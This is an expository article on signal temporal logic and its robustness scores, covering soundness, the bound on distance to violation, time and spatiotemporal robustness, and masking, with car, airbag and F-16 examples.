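# Robustness scores of signal temporal logic as graded measures of safety

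## Signal temporal logic and its standard robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car or the voltage in a circuit. An STL formula combines inequalities on those quantities with time-bounded versions of "always", "eventually" and "until". Given a recording of a system's behavior, a program can check whether the formula holds. It can also compute a number, usually called the robustness score, which is positive when the formula holds with some margin and negative when it fails. Engineers use this score to monitor machines, look for bugs in simulation, plan control inputs and train controllers.

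Signal temporal logic came out of chip design, and Maler and Ničković introduced it in 2004. Their *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* explains that simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex analogue circuit can take hours or days, and that engineers then inspected the output with hand-written scripts they often could not reuse. A formula in the logic replaces the script. Their monitoring tool checks each simulated run against the formula, and they applied the tool to a flash memory and a DDR2 memory interface. Checking runs this way is weaker than proving the circuit correct, because it covers only the runs that have been simulated.

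### Signals, predicates and formulas

A signal is one or more quantities recorded over time, and a trace is one recorded run. Here $x(t)$ stands for the values of all the recorded quantities at time $t$.

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $f$ is called the predicate function. For "the gap to the car ahead is at least 10 metres", $f$ is the gap in metres minus 10. Its value at a given moment is the margin, which is 4 when the gap is 14 m and −1 when the gap is 9 m. A predicate function may also combine several quantities, as in $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$.

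Three constructions build everything else. "Not" turns a formula $\varphi$ into its negation, written $\neg\varphi$. "And" joins two formulas into $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$, which holds when both of them hold. The third construction is a timed "until". The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ holds at time $t$ when $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment from $t$ to $t'$. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at time 0.

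"Eventually within $[a,b]$", written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi$, abbreviates "true until $\varphi$", meaning that $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the window, with no condition on what happens before. "Always within $[a,b]$", written $\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg\Diamond_{[a,b]}\neg\varphi$, meaning that $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window. "Or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\to$) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way.

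Because each window counts from the moment of evaluation, the operators nest, and most of the expressive power comes from nesting. Maler and Ničković give a typical circuit requirement. A voltage-like signal $x$ must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger rises, $|x|$ must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. In symbols:

$$\Box\big(|x|<6 \;\wedge\; (\uparrow\!\textit{trigger} \to \Diamond_{[0,600]}\Box_{[0,300]}\,|x|<1)\big)$$

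The inner part requires that, at some moment in the 600 units after the trigger, $|x|$ is below 1 for the next 300 units. Deciding whether this holds may therefore require up to 900 units of recording after each trigger. In general, the sum of the upper ends of nested windows bounds the length of trace needed to decide a formula.

Definitions of "until" differ slightly, mainly on whether $\varphi_1$ must still hold at time $t'$ itself. Any of these conventions works if the yes-or-no verdict and the numerical score both use it. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* includes $t'$ in the interval for the verdict but excludes it for the score, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, these definitions could give a trace on which $\varphi_1$ fails exactly at $t'$ a positive score and a failing verdict.

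### From a verdict to a number

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how narrowly a trace passes or fails. Donzé and Maler point out that for the requirement $x \le c$, a trace that slightly exceeds $c$ gets the same verdict as one that greatly exceeds it. A narrow pass also gets the same verdict as a comfortable one. The margin matters more for physical systems than for software, because measurements are noisy, simulations have numerical error, and the constants in the model and the formula are often guesses. A slight change to any of these may turn a narrow failure into a pass.

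Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show the same thing with two traces that both satisfy the requirement that if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. When Fainekos and Pappas add a little bounded noise to one of the traces, it no longer satisfies the requirement.

The numerical reading takes almost no new machinery. Donzé and Maler write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. "Not" then becomes a change of sign, "and" becomes the minimum of two values, and "or" becomes the maximum. "Always" is one long "and" over time, hence a minimum, and "eventually" is one long "or", hence a maximum. At the bottom of the formula, the yes-or-no reading takes only the sign of the predicate function. The numerical reading keeps the whole value and leaves every other rule alone. Writing $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the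 standard score of $\varphi$ at time $t$ on a given trace:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x)\ge 0,\,t) &= f(x(t))\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
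\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\,\min_{t''\in[t,\,t']}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In continuous time, a signal may approach a lowest value without reaching it, so the strict definition uses the infimum and supremum instead of the minimum and maximum.

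In the formula for "until", the inner minimum scores a handover from $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_2$ at a candidate time $t'$. It is the smaller of the margin of $\varphi_2$ at $t'$ and the worst margin of $\varphi_1$ up to then, because both conditions must hold. The outer maximum picks the best candidate. If "true" gets the score $+\infty$, the rules for "eventually" and "always" follow from this formula. Setting $\varphi_1$ to "true" removes the inner minimum and leaves the maximum of $\rho(\varphi_2,t')$, which is the rule for "eventually". Two changes of sign then turn that maximum into the minimum for "always".

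This number has several names. Donzé and Maler call it space robustness, and Fainekos and Pappas, who work in the closely related metric temporal logic, call it the robustness estimate. Others call it the robustness degree, which is confusing because Fainekos and Pappas use that term for the signed distance from a trace to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. The standard score bounds this distance but does not always equal it.

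### A car and two limits

Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 10 m to the car ahead and a speed of at most 30 m/s. The formula is $\Box_{[0,3]}\big((\text{gap}-10\ge 0)\wedge(30-\text{speed}\ge 0)\big)$, and the trace has samples at four instants.

| | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Gap margin | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed (m/s) | 24 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
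| Speed margin | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller of the two margins | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"And" takes the smaller margin at each instant, which gives the bottom row, and "always" takes the smallest entry in that row, so the score is 1. Taking the minimum over time first gives the same result, since the worst gap margin is 1, the worst speed margin is 3, and $\min(1,3)=1$. If the gap at $t=2$ had been 9.5 m, its margin and the score would both have been −0.5.

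The same trace can illustrate the other operators. "At some instant the gap is at least 13.5 m" has margins 0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5. Their maximum is 0.5, so the formula holds, but only because of the first instant. For "until", take "the gap stays at least 10 m until, at $t=2$ or $t=3$, the speed is at most 25.5 m/s". At $t=2$, the speed margin is −1.5 and the smallest gap margin is 1, so the score is the smaller of the two, −1.5. At $t=3$, the speed margin is 0.5 and the smallest gap margin is still 1, so the score is 0.5. The formula's robustness is the larger of these scores, 0.5, so it holds.

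The minimum in this calculation compares metres with metres per second. The gap counts as the tighter constraint because 1 is less than 3, but it is not obvious that 1 m of spare gap is less than 3 m/s of spare speed in any sense that a driver would recognise. The definition uses the numbers that the predicate functions return, whatever their units.

The score also measures slack in value, not in time. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some point within a window. One is positive for most of the window, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive only just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak and so have the same score, although a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes.

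The four samples also don't record what happens between them. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a score computed from samples also determines whether the continuous signal satisfies the formula. The main condition is that the signal must not stray further between samples than the score allows. For the car, the gap must always stay less than 1 m from its sampled values.

### Soundness, and why zero decides nothing

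The standard robustness score is sound, meaning that a positive score implies that the formula holds and a negative score implies that it fails. Without this property, the score would be of little use. Fainekos and Pappas prove soundness by induction on the structure of the formula. Both implications must be proved together because negation swaps them.

The claim holds for a predicate because $f(x(t))\ge 0$ is true when $f(x(t))$ is positive and false when it is negative. Now suppose the claim holds for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. If $\neg\varphi_1$ has a positive score, then $\varphi_1$ has a negative one, so $\varphi_1$ fails and $\neg\varphi_1$ holds. The negative case is symmetric. If $\min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\rho(\varphi_2,t))$ is positive, both scores are positive, so both formulas hold and so does their conjunction. If it is negative, at least one score is negative, so the corresponding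 formula fails and so does the conjunction.

For "until", a positive score means that some candidate $t'$ has a positive inner minimum. Then $\varphi_2$ has a positive score at $t'$ and $\varphi_1$ has a positive score at every moment up to $t'$, so both hold where the definition requires. A negative score means that every candidate has a negative inner minimum. For each $t'$, either $\varphi_2$ fails at $t'$ or $\varphi_1$ fails at some moment up to $t'$, so the "until" fails. "Always", "eventually" and "or" are abbreviations, so they need no separate proof.

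The proof does not cover a score of exactly zero, and it could not, because one cannot tell from a zero score whether the formula counts the boundary as safe. If the car's gap at $t=2$ had been exactly 10 m, the margin and the score would both be 0, and the requirement of *at least* 10 m would hold. A requirement of *more than* 10 m would fail, even though its predicate function is also the gap minus 10 and gives the same margins and score. In the other direction, one can conclude only that a formula that holds has a score of at least zero and a formula that fails has a score of at most zero.

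Donzé and Maler try to settle the case of a zero score by defining the sign of 0 as +1. They then state soundness as an equation in which the verdict equals the sign of the score. This works for "gap at least 10 m" when the gap is exactly 10 m, but it fails for the formula's negation. The negation has score $-0=0$, whose sign is also +1, so the equation would make both the formula and its negation true.

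A formula that is always true and one that is always false can both score 0. At a gap of exactly 10 m, "the gap is at least 10 m, or it is not" scores $\max(0,0)=0$, and "the gap is at least 10 m, and it is not" scores $\min(0,0)=0$. Fainekos and Pappas give an example of a formula that is true of every signal but scores 0 on a constant signal at the boundary.

In practice, the way to avoid the ambiguity of a zero score is to keep predicates from evaluating to exactly 0. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017) do this by adding a small positive constant to their encoding of each predicate. Exact zeros are rare in real-valued measurements, but scores such as 0.001 are fairly common. Such a score formally settles the verdict, but any realistic amount of noise could overturn it.

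### Who computes scores, and for what

A score takes little computation. A program first computes the margins of the innermost predicates from the recording, then works outwards, producing a signal for each sub-formula that gives its score at every moment. Most of the computation goes into the running minimum or maximum over a sliding window. The implementation by Donzé and Maler scaled well with the size of the formula, while TaLiRo, the only other tool they knew of at the time, seemed in some cases to need exponentially growing time and memory. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, later made the computation linear in the length of the signal by using streaming algorithms from signal processing. Their algorithm is part of Breach, a toolbox that, like S-TaLiRo, scores finished recordings.

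Monitoring a machine while it runs is harder, because a formula about the next ten seconds cannot yet be fully evaluated. Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in *RTAMT*, present a monitoring library for robots that rewrites the formula to refer only to the past and reports the score once the window has closed. One of their requirements is that the commanded and actual speeds of a simulated robot never differ by 0.5 or more. Updating the score of an "always" over a window of a million samples took 0.046 seconds with their C++ code and 72 seconds with their Python code, though at a thousand samples both took less than a millisecond. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, instead define a score for a partial trace.

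Controllers can be designed to increase the score. Raman and colleagues use model predictive control, in which a controller plans its inputs over a finite horizon, applies only the first, observes the result and plans again. They translate the STL formula into constraints on each planning problem, and maximise the score when the designer has given no other objective. They tried this on a building's heating and ventilation and on a small power grid.

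In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Smith and Leahy (2026) also maximise the score, for teams of robots that must reach certain regions in time with the right sensors. Each margin is the number of suitable robots present minus the number required. The paper also describes gradient-based planners, which replace the score with a smooth approximation, and neural networks that learn to map a formula directly to control inputs.

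These uses rest on different ideas of what the score is, and the literature has four main ones. The oldest treats the score as a distance, so the car's score of 1 bounds how far its trace can move before the verdict flips. Others argue that a good score should be some kind of average, because the car's score comes from one gap at one instant, and the other seven margins could change a good deal without affecting it. Engineers who test systems use the score to guide a search for inputs that drive it below zero, so they want a score that leads the search there quickly. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the score is a reward that the program tries to maximise on average over many runs.

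## The view that the score is a distance to violation

On the oldest reading, the car's score of 1 also covers traces that nobody recorded. If the gap sensor was off by up to 0.9 m at each instant and the speed sensor by up to 0.9 m/s, the real trace must still satisfy the requirement. An engineer can conclude this from the formula and the recording alone, without a model of the car or a probability distribution for the sensor errors. This is the best argument for the standard score where safety is at stake, but it depends on a theorem with a condition that papers often omit.

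### The robustness degree

Fainekos and Pappas start from a distance $d$ between two values at a single moment, such as the ordinary Euclidean distance between two points. They take the distance between two traces $x$ and $y$ to be the largest difference between them at any moment:

$$D(x,y)=\sup_t\, d\big(x(t),y(t)\big)$$

All traces closer to $x$ than some radius $r$ form a tube around it. The robustness degree is the signed distance from $x$ to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict:

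$$
\deg(\varphi,x)=
\begin{cases}
\;\;\,\inf\{D(x,y) : y \text{ fails } \varphi\} & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\
-\inf\{D(x,y) : y \text{ satisfies } \varphi\} & \text{if } x \text{ fails } \varphi
\end{cases}
$$

The absolute value of the robustness degree is the radius of the widest tube around the trace $x$ in which every trace gets the same verdict as $x$. If no trace has the opposite verdict, the degree is infinite.

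For a trace with finitely many samples, the degree can be computed exactly by listing every combination of predicates that could hold at each sample, keeping the combinations that satisfy the formula, and measuring the trace's distance to the boundary of the region they cover. Fainekos and Pappas do this for a trace of two samples and the requirement that a quantity lie in $[1,2]$ until it lies in $[0,1)$. (In their version of "until", the first condition need not hold at the moment when the second becomes true.) Two predicates at two samples give 16 combinations, of which four are possible and satisfy the formula. The trace $(1,\,0.5)$ has degree 0.5, because its second sample must move by 0.5 before the formula fails. The trace $(1.7,\,1.3)$ fails and has degree −0.3.

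With $p$ predicates and $n$ samples there are $2^{pn}$ combinations. The car's four instants and two limits give 256, and a hundred instants would give about $10^{60}$. Fainekos and Pappas therefore use the standard score as a substitute that takes less computation, and they prove the direction of its error.

### Why the score cannot exceed the degree

Their theorem is that the standard score never exceeds the robustness degree in absolute value:

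$$|\rho(\varphi,x)| \le |\deg(\varphi,x)|$$

Here $\rho(\varphi,x)$ is the score of the whole trace, evaluated at time 0. Any disturbance smaller than this score leaves the verdict unchanged.

There is a short way to see why this holds. Assume that no predicate function changes by more than the signal does, so that moving $x(t)$ by a distance $r$ changes each margin by at most $r$. A minimum or maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changes most, and a change of sign doesn't affect the size of a change. The whole recursive calculation therefore has the same property as the predicate functions:

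$$|\rho(\varphi,x)-\rho(\varphi,y)| \le D(x,y)$$

Let $x$ satisfy the formula with a positive score, and let $y$ be any trace that fails it. By soundness, $y$ has a score of at most zero, so the two scores differ by at least $\rho(\varphi,x)$. Every failing trace, including the nearest, is therefore at least $\rho(\varphi,x)$ away from $x$. The argument for a negative score is the same with the roles reversed.

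One simulated run can therefore show that a whole family of runs satisfies the formula. Suppose an engineer knows that small changes in a system's starting point, or bounded disturbances, move its signals by at most $\delta$. If the nominal run scores more than $\delta$, all of those runs satisfy the formula. Fainekos and Pappas report that earlier work used this idea to verify linear systems over a bounded time. One of the signals they plot is $\sin t+\sin 2t$, which peaks at about 1.76. It scores about 0.24 on the requirement that it always stay between −2 and 2, and every signal that stays within 0.24 of it also meets the requirement.

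If a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", and the trace satisfies it, the inequality is an equality and the score is the robustness degree. Fainekos and Pappas prove this for any choice of the distance $d$. The car's requirement has this form, so its score of 1 is the true distance to the nearest violation. Many other safety requirements do too, since they only require certain quantities to stay within limits at all times. The equality also holds for formulas built from predicates, "or" and "eventually" when the trace violates them.

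### The condition on predicate functions

The proof assumed that a margin never changes faster than the signal. Fainekos and Pappas guarantee this by defining a predicate as a set of allowed values and its margin as the signed distance from the current value to the edge of that set. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, rely on the same property of signed distances. Signed distance is also the best choice, because no other predicate function that meets the condition and describes the same set gives larger margins.

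Signal temporal logic, as most people use it, allows any predicate function with the right sign, so the score can exceed the distance to violation and the guarantee can fail. "The gap is at least 10 m" can be written as $\text{gap}-10\ge 0$ or as $\text{gap}^2-100\ge 0$. At a gap of 11 m, the first gives a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 21, but shrinking the gap by just over 1 m violates both.

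The condition that predicates be measured by signed distance is easily dropped when one paper cites another. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) states the bound for scores built directly on predicate functions, but cites Fainekos and Pappas, who proved it for signed distances. The difference shows in one of the paper's own predicates, whose function is $x_1-x_2+1$. A point where this function equals 2 is only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from the nearest point where it equals 0. If a trace keeps the function at 2 throughout, "always" scores 2, but a disturbance slightly larger than $\sqrt2$ can violate it.

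For affine predicate functions, meaning a weighted sum of the quantities plus a constant, the repair is simple. Write $f(x)=c\cdot x+e$, where $c$ is the vector of weights. The quickest way to change $f$ is to move along $c$, and each unit of movement in that direction changes $f$ by $\|c\|$, the length of $c$. The distance to the boundary is therefore $|f(x)|/\|c\|$, and dividing the function by $\|c\|$ turns it into a signed distance:

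$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{c\cdot x+e}{\|c\|}$$

At the point $(2,1)$, the predicate $x_1+2x_2-2\ge0$ has a raw margin of 2. Dividing by the norm of the weight vector, $\|c\|=\sqrt5$, gives a Euclidean distance to violation of about 0.89. If each quantity can independently be wrong by up to the same amount, the worst case shifts both at once, and the right divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3. The distance is then $2/3$, and lowering both quantities by $2/3$ brings the function to zero.

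Even a simple gap requirement can need this correction. If the trace records the gap, $\text{gap}-10$ is already a signed distance, but if it records the positions of the two cars, the gap is their sum with weights 1 and −1. A trace with 1 m of gap to spare is then a Euclidean distance of about 0.71 m from violation, because moving each car half a metre toward the other uses up the spare gap.

One can also keep the raw predicate functions and correct the guarantee instead. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) does this for controllers of coupled subsystems, where each group treats its neighbours' behaviour as a disturbance. The score of the disturbed trace is at least the score of the planned one, minus the largest change that the disturbance can cause in any predicate function.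 In the example above, an error of up to 0.5 in each quantity can change $x_1+2x_2-2$ by up to 1.5, so a planned score of 2 guarantees a score of at least 0.5 for the disturbed trace.

Curved or irregular regions have no such formula, so someone has to compute the distance to their edge. Schön and Lindemann do this for a no-fly zone in a flight simulation.

### Where the bound is loose

Even with signed distances, the score can be far below the true distance. The requirement "$x$ is at least 0 or $x$ is at most 5" holds for every number. At $x=2.5$ both margins are 2.5, so the score is 2.5. But no disturbance can break the requirement, so its robustness degree is infinite.

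The magnitude of a negative score can also be smaller than the distance to satisfaction. For "$x$ is at least 0 and $y$ is at least 0" at the point $(-3,-4)$, the score is −4, the worse of the two margins. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is the origin, at a Euclidean distance of 5. Moving the point by 4 could fix $y$, but $x$ would still be negative.

Fainekos and Pappas attribute the looseness to the fact that distances to separate sets do not determine the distance to their combination. For a trace that satisfies the formula, the looseness comes from "or", from conditions that are always true, and from the choice of the best moment in "until". The two-sample trace $(1,\,0.5)$ illustrates the last of these. Its degree is 0.5, but its score is 0 because its first sample lies on the edge of $[1,2]$. If that sample drops below 1, it enters $[0,1)$ and the formula holds immediately.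 The recursive calculation evaluates each candidate moment separately and takes the best, so it does not account for one candidate satisfying the formula when the other fails.

This is tolerable for verification, since the true margin is at least as large as the score, but it can cause traces to be ranked wrongly. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a requirement that $x$ always lie in $(-1,2)$ or in $(-2,1)$, which together make up $(-2,2)$. A signal that stays at 0 scores 1, but its true distance to violation is 2. A signal that stays at 0.5 scores 1.5, which is also its true distance. The second signal has the higher score even though it is closer to violation, so a controller that maximises the score would move away from the safest point. Rewriting the formula as one interval removes the problem here, but overlaps are harder to spot in a long formula.

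Another reason a low score need not mean danger is that the robustness degree covers every conceivable trace, including those the system could never produce. The nearest trace that violates the car's requirement may be one in which the gap shrinks by a metre for an instant and then recovers, which no real car can do. Schön and Lindemann leave using a system's dynamics to future work.

### How far events may shift

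So far the disturbances have changed the values of a signal and left its timing alone. Donzé and Maler's time robustness covers the other case. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, compute it by first finding, at each moment, how long the verdict on each predicate stays the same. The result is positive if the predicate holds and negative if it fails. In one of their examples, the verdicts and the resulting values are:

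| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate holds | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Time robustness, looking forward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The predicate holds at sample 3 and at the next two samples, so the value at sample 3 is 2. If everything happened up to two samples early, the predicate would still hold at sample 3. Counting backward instead gives the tolerance to delay. The rest of the calculation uses the same minimum and maximum as the standard score, and the result is sound in the same sense and also ambiguous at zero.

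In *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues consider a log of events and a rule that a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after a request. If the request comes at time 5, the window runs from 15 to 25. A response at time 16 has a time robustness of 1, a response at 22 has 3, and a response at 20, the middle of the window, has 5. Silvetti and colleagues prove that if the recorded times change, time robustness changes by at most the total size of those changes. For the response at 20, moving the request 2.5 units later and the response 2.5 units earlier would use up the whole margin of 5.

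For several signals, *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) defines a synchronous version, in which every predicate shifts in time by the same amount, and an asynchronous version, in which each may shift by a different amount. The synchronous value is always at least as large in magnitude, because shifting all the predicates together is only one of the ways they can shift. The asynchronous version is appropriate when, for example, the gap sensor and the speed sensor have different delays. It can also underestimate how long the formula keeps holding. In one of the paper's examples, the asynchronous value of "$p$ or $q$" is 1, although the formula holds for at least four more samples, because one predicate is true when the other stops being true.

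Unlike the standard score, which does not measure tolerance to shifts in time, time robustness does not measure how far a signal's value is from its threshold. A signal that stays barely above its threshold for an hour has a large time robustness, although the slightest noise in its value would push it below.

### Metres and seconds together

Schön and Lindemann show that reporting both numbers, one for value and one for time, is misleading. Suppose a car must have passed a line by a deadline, and at the deadline it is 6 m beyond the line and moving at 2 m/s. It tolerates a position error of 6 m if the timing is exact, and a delay of 3 s if the position is exact. It doesn't tolerate both together, or even a 4 m error with a 2 s delay, because each second of delay reduces the 6 m margin by 2 m.

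Their spatiotemporal robustness is therefore a set of pairs $(\Delta_X,\Delta_T)$. A pair is admissible if the formula still holds under every disturbance that changes values by at most $\Delta_X$ and shifts each signal by at most $\Delta_T$ in time. The set contains the admissible pairs in which neither number can be increased without reducing the other, known as a Pareto set. If time shifts are limited to whole seconds, the set for the car at the line is $(6,0)$, $(4,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(0,3)$. An engineer who expects errors of up to 3 m and delays of up to 1 s can tell that $(3,1)$ is admissible, because $(4,1)$ allows larger errors with the same delay.

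Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so Schön and Lindemann apply the recursive calculation to curves instead of numbers. For each predicate, they find the admissible pairs, which form a region under a curve. They then take the intersection of these regions for "and" and the union for "or". They prove that the resulting curve never lies above the true one, which extends Fainekos and Pappas's bound from one kind of disturbance to two.

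Schön and Lindemann refuse to merge metres and seconds into one number because a single number doesn't give the largest disturbances in value and time that a trace can withstand together. They therefore call earlier scalar combinations, including one by Donzé and Maler, heuristics. A merged number would also need a conversion rate, which differs from trace to trace. In the example of the car at the line, the rate was 2 m per second because the car was moving at 2 m/s. They also take a scene from the Waymo Open Dataset in which a vehicle passes a crossroads moments before a pedestrian crosses, and require the two to stay at least 1 m apart. The trade-off between disturbances in value and time is almost a straight line, but its slope is not proportional to the relative speed of vehicle and pedestrian, as one might expect. When they fix the pedestrian on the pavement, the line becomes a curve,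 so the rate can vary even within one trace.

Their other example is a simulated F-16 that must avoid a no-fly zone, clear a corridor by a certain time and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800. The climb limits the tolerable position error for time shifts under 30 steps, and the corridor limits it from 30 steps on. A single score would have shown only the climb as the weak point. The details need some caution because the climb formula as printed cannot hold. It requires the altitude to be below 1,600 feet *until* it is above 1,800, and the paper's definition of "until" requires both conditions to hold at the moment the second is met. The computation presumably used a looser condition.

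If tolerance to noise and tolerance to delay are scored separately, some traces cannot be ranked. When one trace tolerates more noise and another more delay, neither is more robust until someone decides how much each kind of disturbance matters. This is a minor problem for monitoring, but an optimiser needs that decision to choose between two plans.

### Which distance?

Everything above depends on the distance $d$, which the theory does not supply. The point $(-3,-4)$ was 5 away from satisfying its requirement in Euclidean distance. If the distance is instead the larger of the two changes, the point is 4 away, which agrees with the score. For the car, $d$ must compare a change in metres with a change in metres per second, so the care Schön and Lindemann take with metres and seconds does not extend to the units combined in their single spatial number.

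Taking the largest difference over time is also a choice, and it suits some signals poorly. A recording of a heartbeat is mostly flat, with brief spikes. Shifting a spike of height 1 by slightly more than its own width produces a largest difference of 1 from the original recording, and so does deleting the spike. A cardiologist would call the shifted recording practically unchanged but would call the deleted spike a missed beat. Problems with cardiac signals led Houssam Abbas and Rahul Mangharam to generalise the robust semantics of metric temporal logic.

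Defenders of the distance reading can answer that the metric should reflect the expected disturbances. Suppose the car's gap sensor has errors of up to 0.5 m and its speed sensor errors of up to 2 m/s. One can then divide each change by its sensor's maximum error and take the larger result as the distance. The worst gap margin of 1 m becomes 2, and the worst speed margin of 3 m/s becomes 1.5. The score is now 1.5, meaning that the verdict stays the same for errors up to one and a half times the expected ones, and speed now has a smaller margin than the gap. The theorem still applies, and the score has a clearer meaning.

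This answer works for comparing quantities at one moment, but not for comparing moments with each other. The recursive score depends on measuring disturbances by their largest value over time. Suppose a signal stays at 1 for 100 samples and must always be at least 0, but disturbances are measured by their average over time. Lowering a single sample by slightly more than 1 breaks the requirement with an average disturbance of about 0.01, although the original signal's score is 1. Schön and Lindemann note a similar restriction in their method, which can treat each moment separately only because they measure disturbances by the largest value. Someone who cares about average noise, or who regards a slightly shifted heartbeat as the same heartbeat, needs a different calculation, not just a different $d$.

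### Rules that never come into play

Many requirements are conditional, such as "if the gap is under 20 m, the speed must be under 15 m/s". This rule holds when the gap is at least 20 m or the speed is under 15 m/s, so its score is the larger of $\text{gap}-20$ and $15-\text{speed}$. A driver with a gap of 80 m and a speed of 25 m/s scores $\max(60,-10)=60$, while a careful driver with a gap of 21 m and a speed of 12 m/s scores $\max(1,3)=3$.

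The score of 60 is correct as a distance, because the gap would have to shrink by 60 m before the car broke the rule. But it comes entirely from the empty road. If another car pulled in 15 m ahead, this driver would break the rule at once and the careful one would not. Reading the score as a grade for the driver, or for the software that drives, therefore leads to the wrong conclusion. Putting "always" in front of the rule helps when the gap closes at some point in the trace, because the minimum then comes from the difficult moments. If the gap never closes, the score contains no information about how the car would have behaved if it had.

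Interface-aware STL, an extension of the logic by Ferrère, Ničković, Donzé and colleagues, deals with this by labelling each signal as an input or an output of the system. One of its scores measures how much the outputs can change before the verdict changes, with the inputs held fixed. In practice, a predicate on inputs then counts as $+\infty$ if it holds and $-\infty$ if it doesn't. If the gap is an input and the speed an output, the fast driver on the empty road scores $\max(+\infty,-10)=+\infty$. No speed could break the rule there, so the moment doesn't test the driver. At a gap of 15 m and a speed of 25 m/s, the standard score is $\max(-5,-10)=-5$, because the smallest repair is to widen the gap by 5 m. With the gap fixed, the score is −10, which is how much the driver has to slow down. A separate measure, input vacuity, concerns how far the inputs alone determine the verdict.

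The labels are clearest when the outside world sets the inputs, as with a driver's pedal or a reference signal. The gap is harder to label because it depends on both the car ahead and how hard the following car has been braking. If the gap is treated as an input, the score doesn't penalize a controller for having driven too close earlier, but if it is treated as an output, the score is 60 again.

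## The view that every margin should count

Suppose the car makes two drives, each measured at four instants. On the first, its gap margins are 4, 2, 1 and 3 m, as in the earlier table. On the second, the margin is 1 m at every instant. Both drives score 1, and both scores are exact distances to violation. But the car had more room at three of the four instants on the first drive, and a passenger would probably call that drive safer.

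The passenger has a point even if all that matters is whether the car breaks the rule. Suppose each instant has an independent 5% chance of a disturbance that shrinks the gap by 1.5 m. On the varying drive, a disturbance causes a violation only at the instant with a margin of 1, so the chance of a violation is 5%. On the steady drive, a disturbance at any of the four instants causes a violation, so the chance is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%.

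The standard score cannot reflect this difference because the minimum hides every change in a term that is not the smallest. This effect is called masking, or shadowing in some papers. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, use "masking" for the hidden parts of a formula and "locality" for the dependence on a single moment. They object that margins that don't affect the score give an optimiser no information, and that the plans it finds are brittle because they depend on one instant going well.

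### Averaging over deadlines

One way to make more of the trace count is to change how the score treats time. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, consider a rule that an airbag must open within 10 ms of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 ms gets the same standard score as one that opens after 9.99 ms. Their "averaged eventually" operator scores the requirement for every deadline up to the real one, then takes the average:

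$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \rho^+\big(\Diamond_{[a,\tau]}\varphi\big)\,d\tau$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the score if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the airbag signal jump from −1 to 1 when the bag opens. Every deadline before that moment contributes 0 and every later one contributes 1, so the early airbag scores 0.9 and the late one 0.001.

Akazaki and Hasuo compute a separate negative score from the negative parts. If they averaged positive and negative values, the two could cancel, and a positive result would no longer show that the formula holds.

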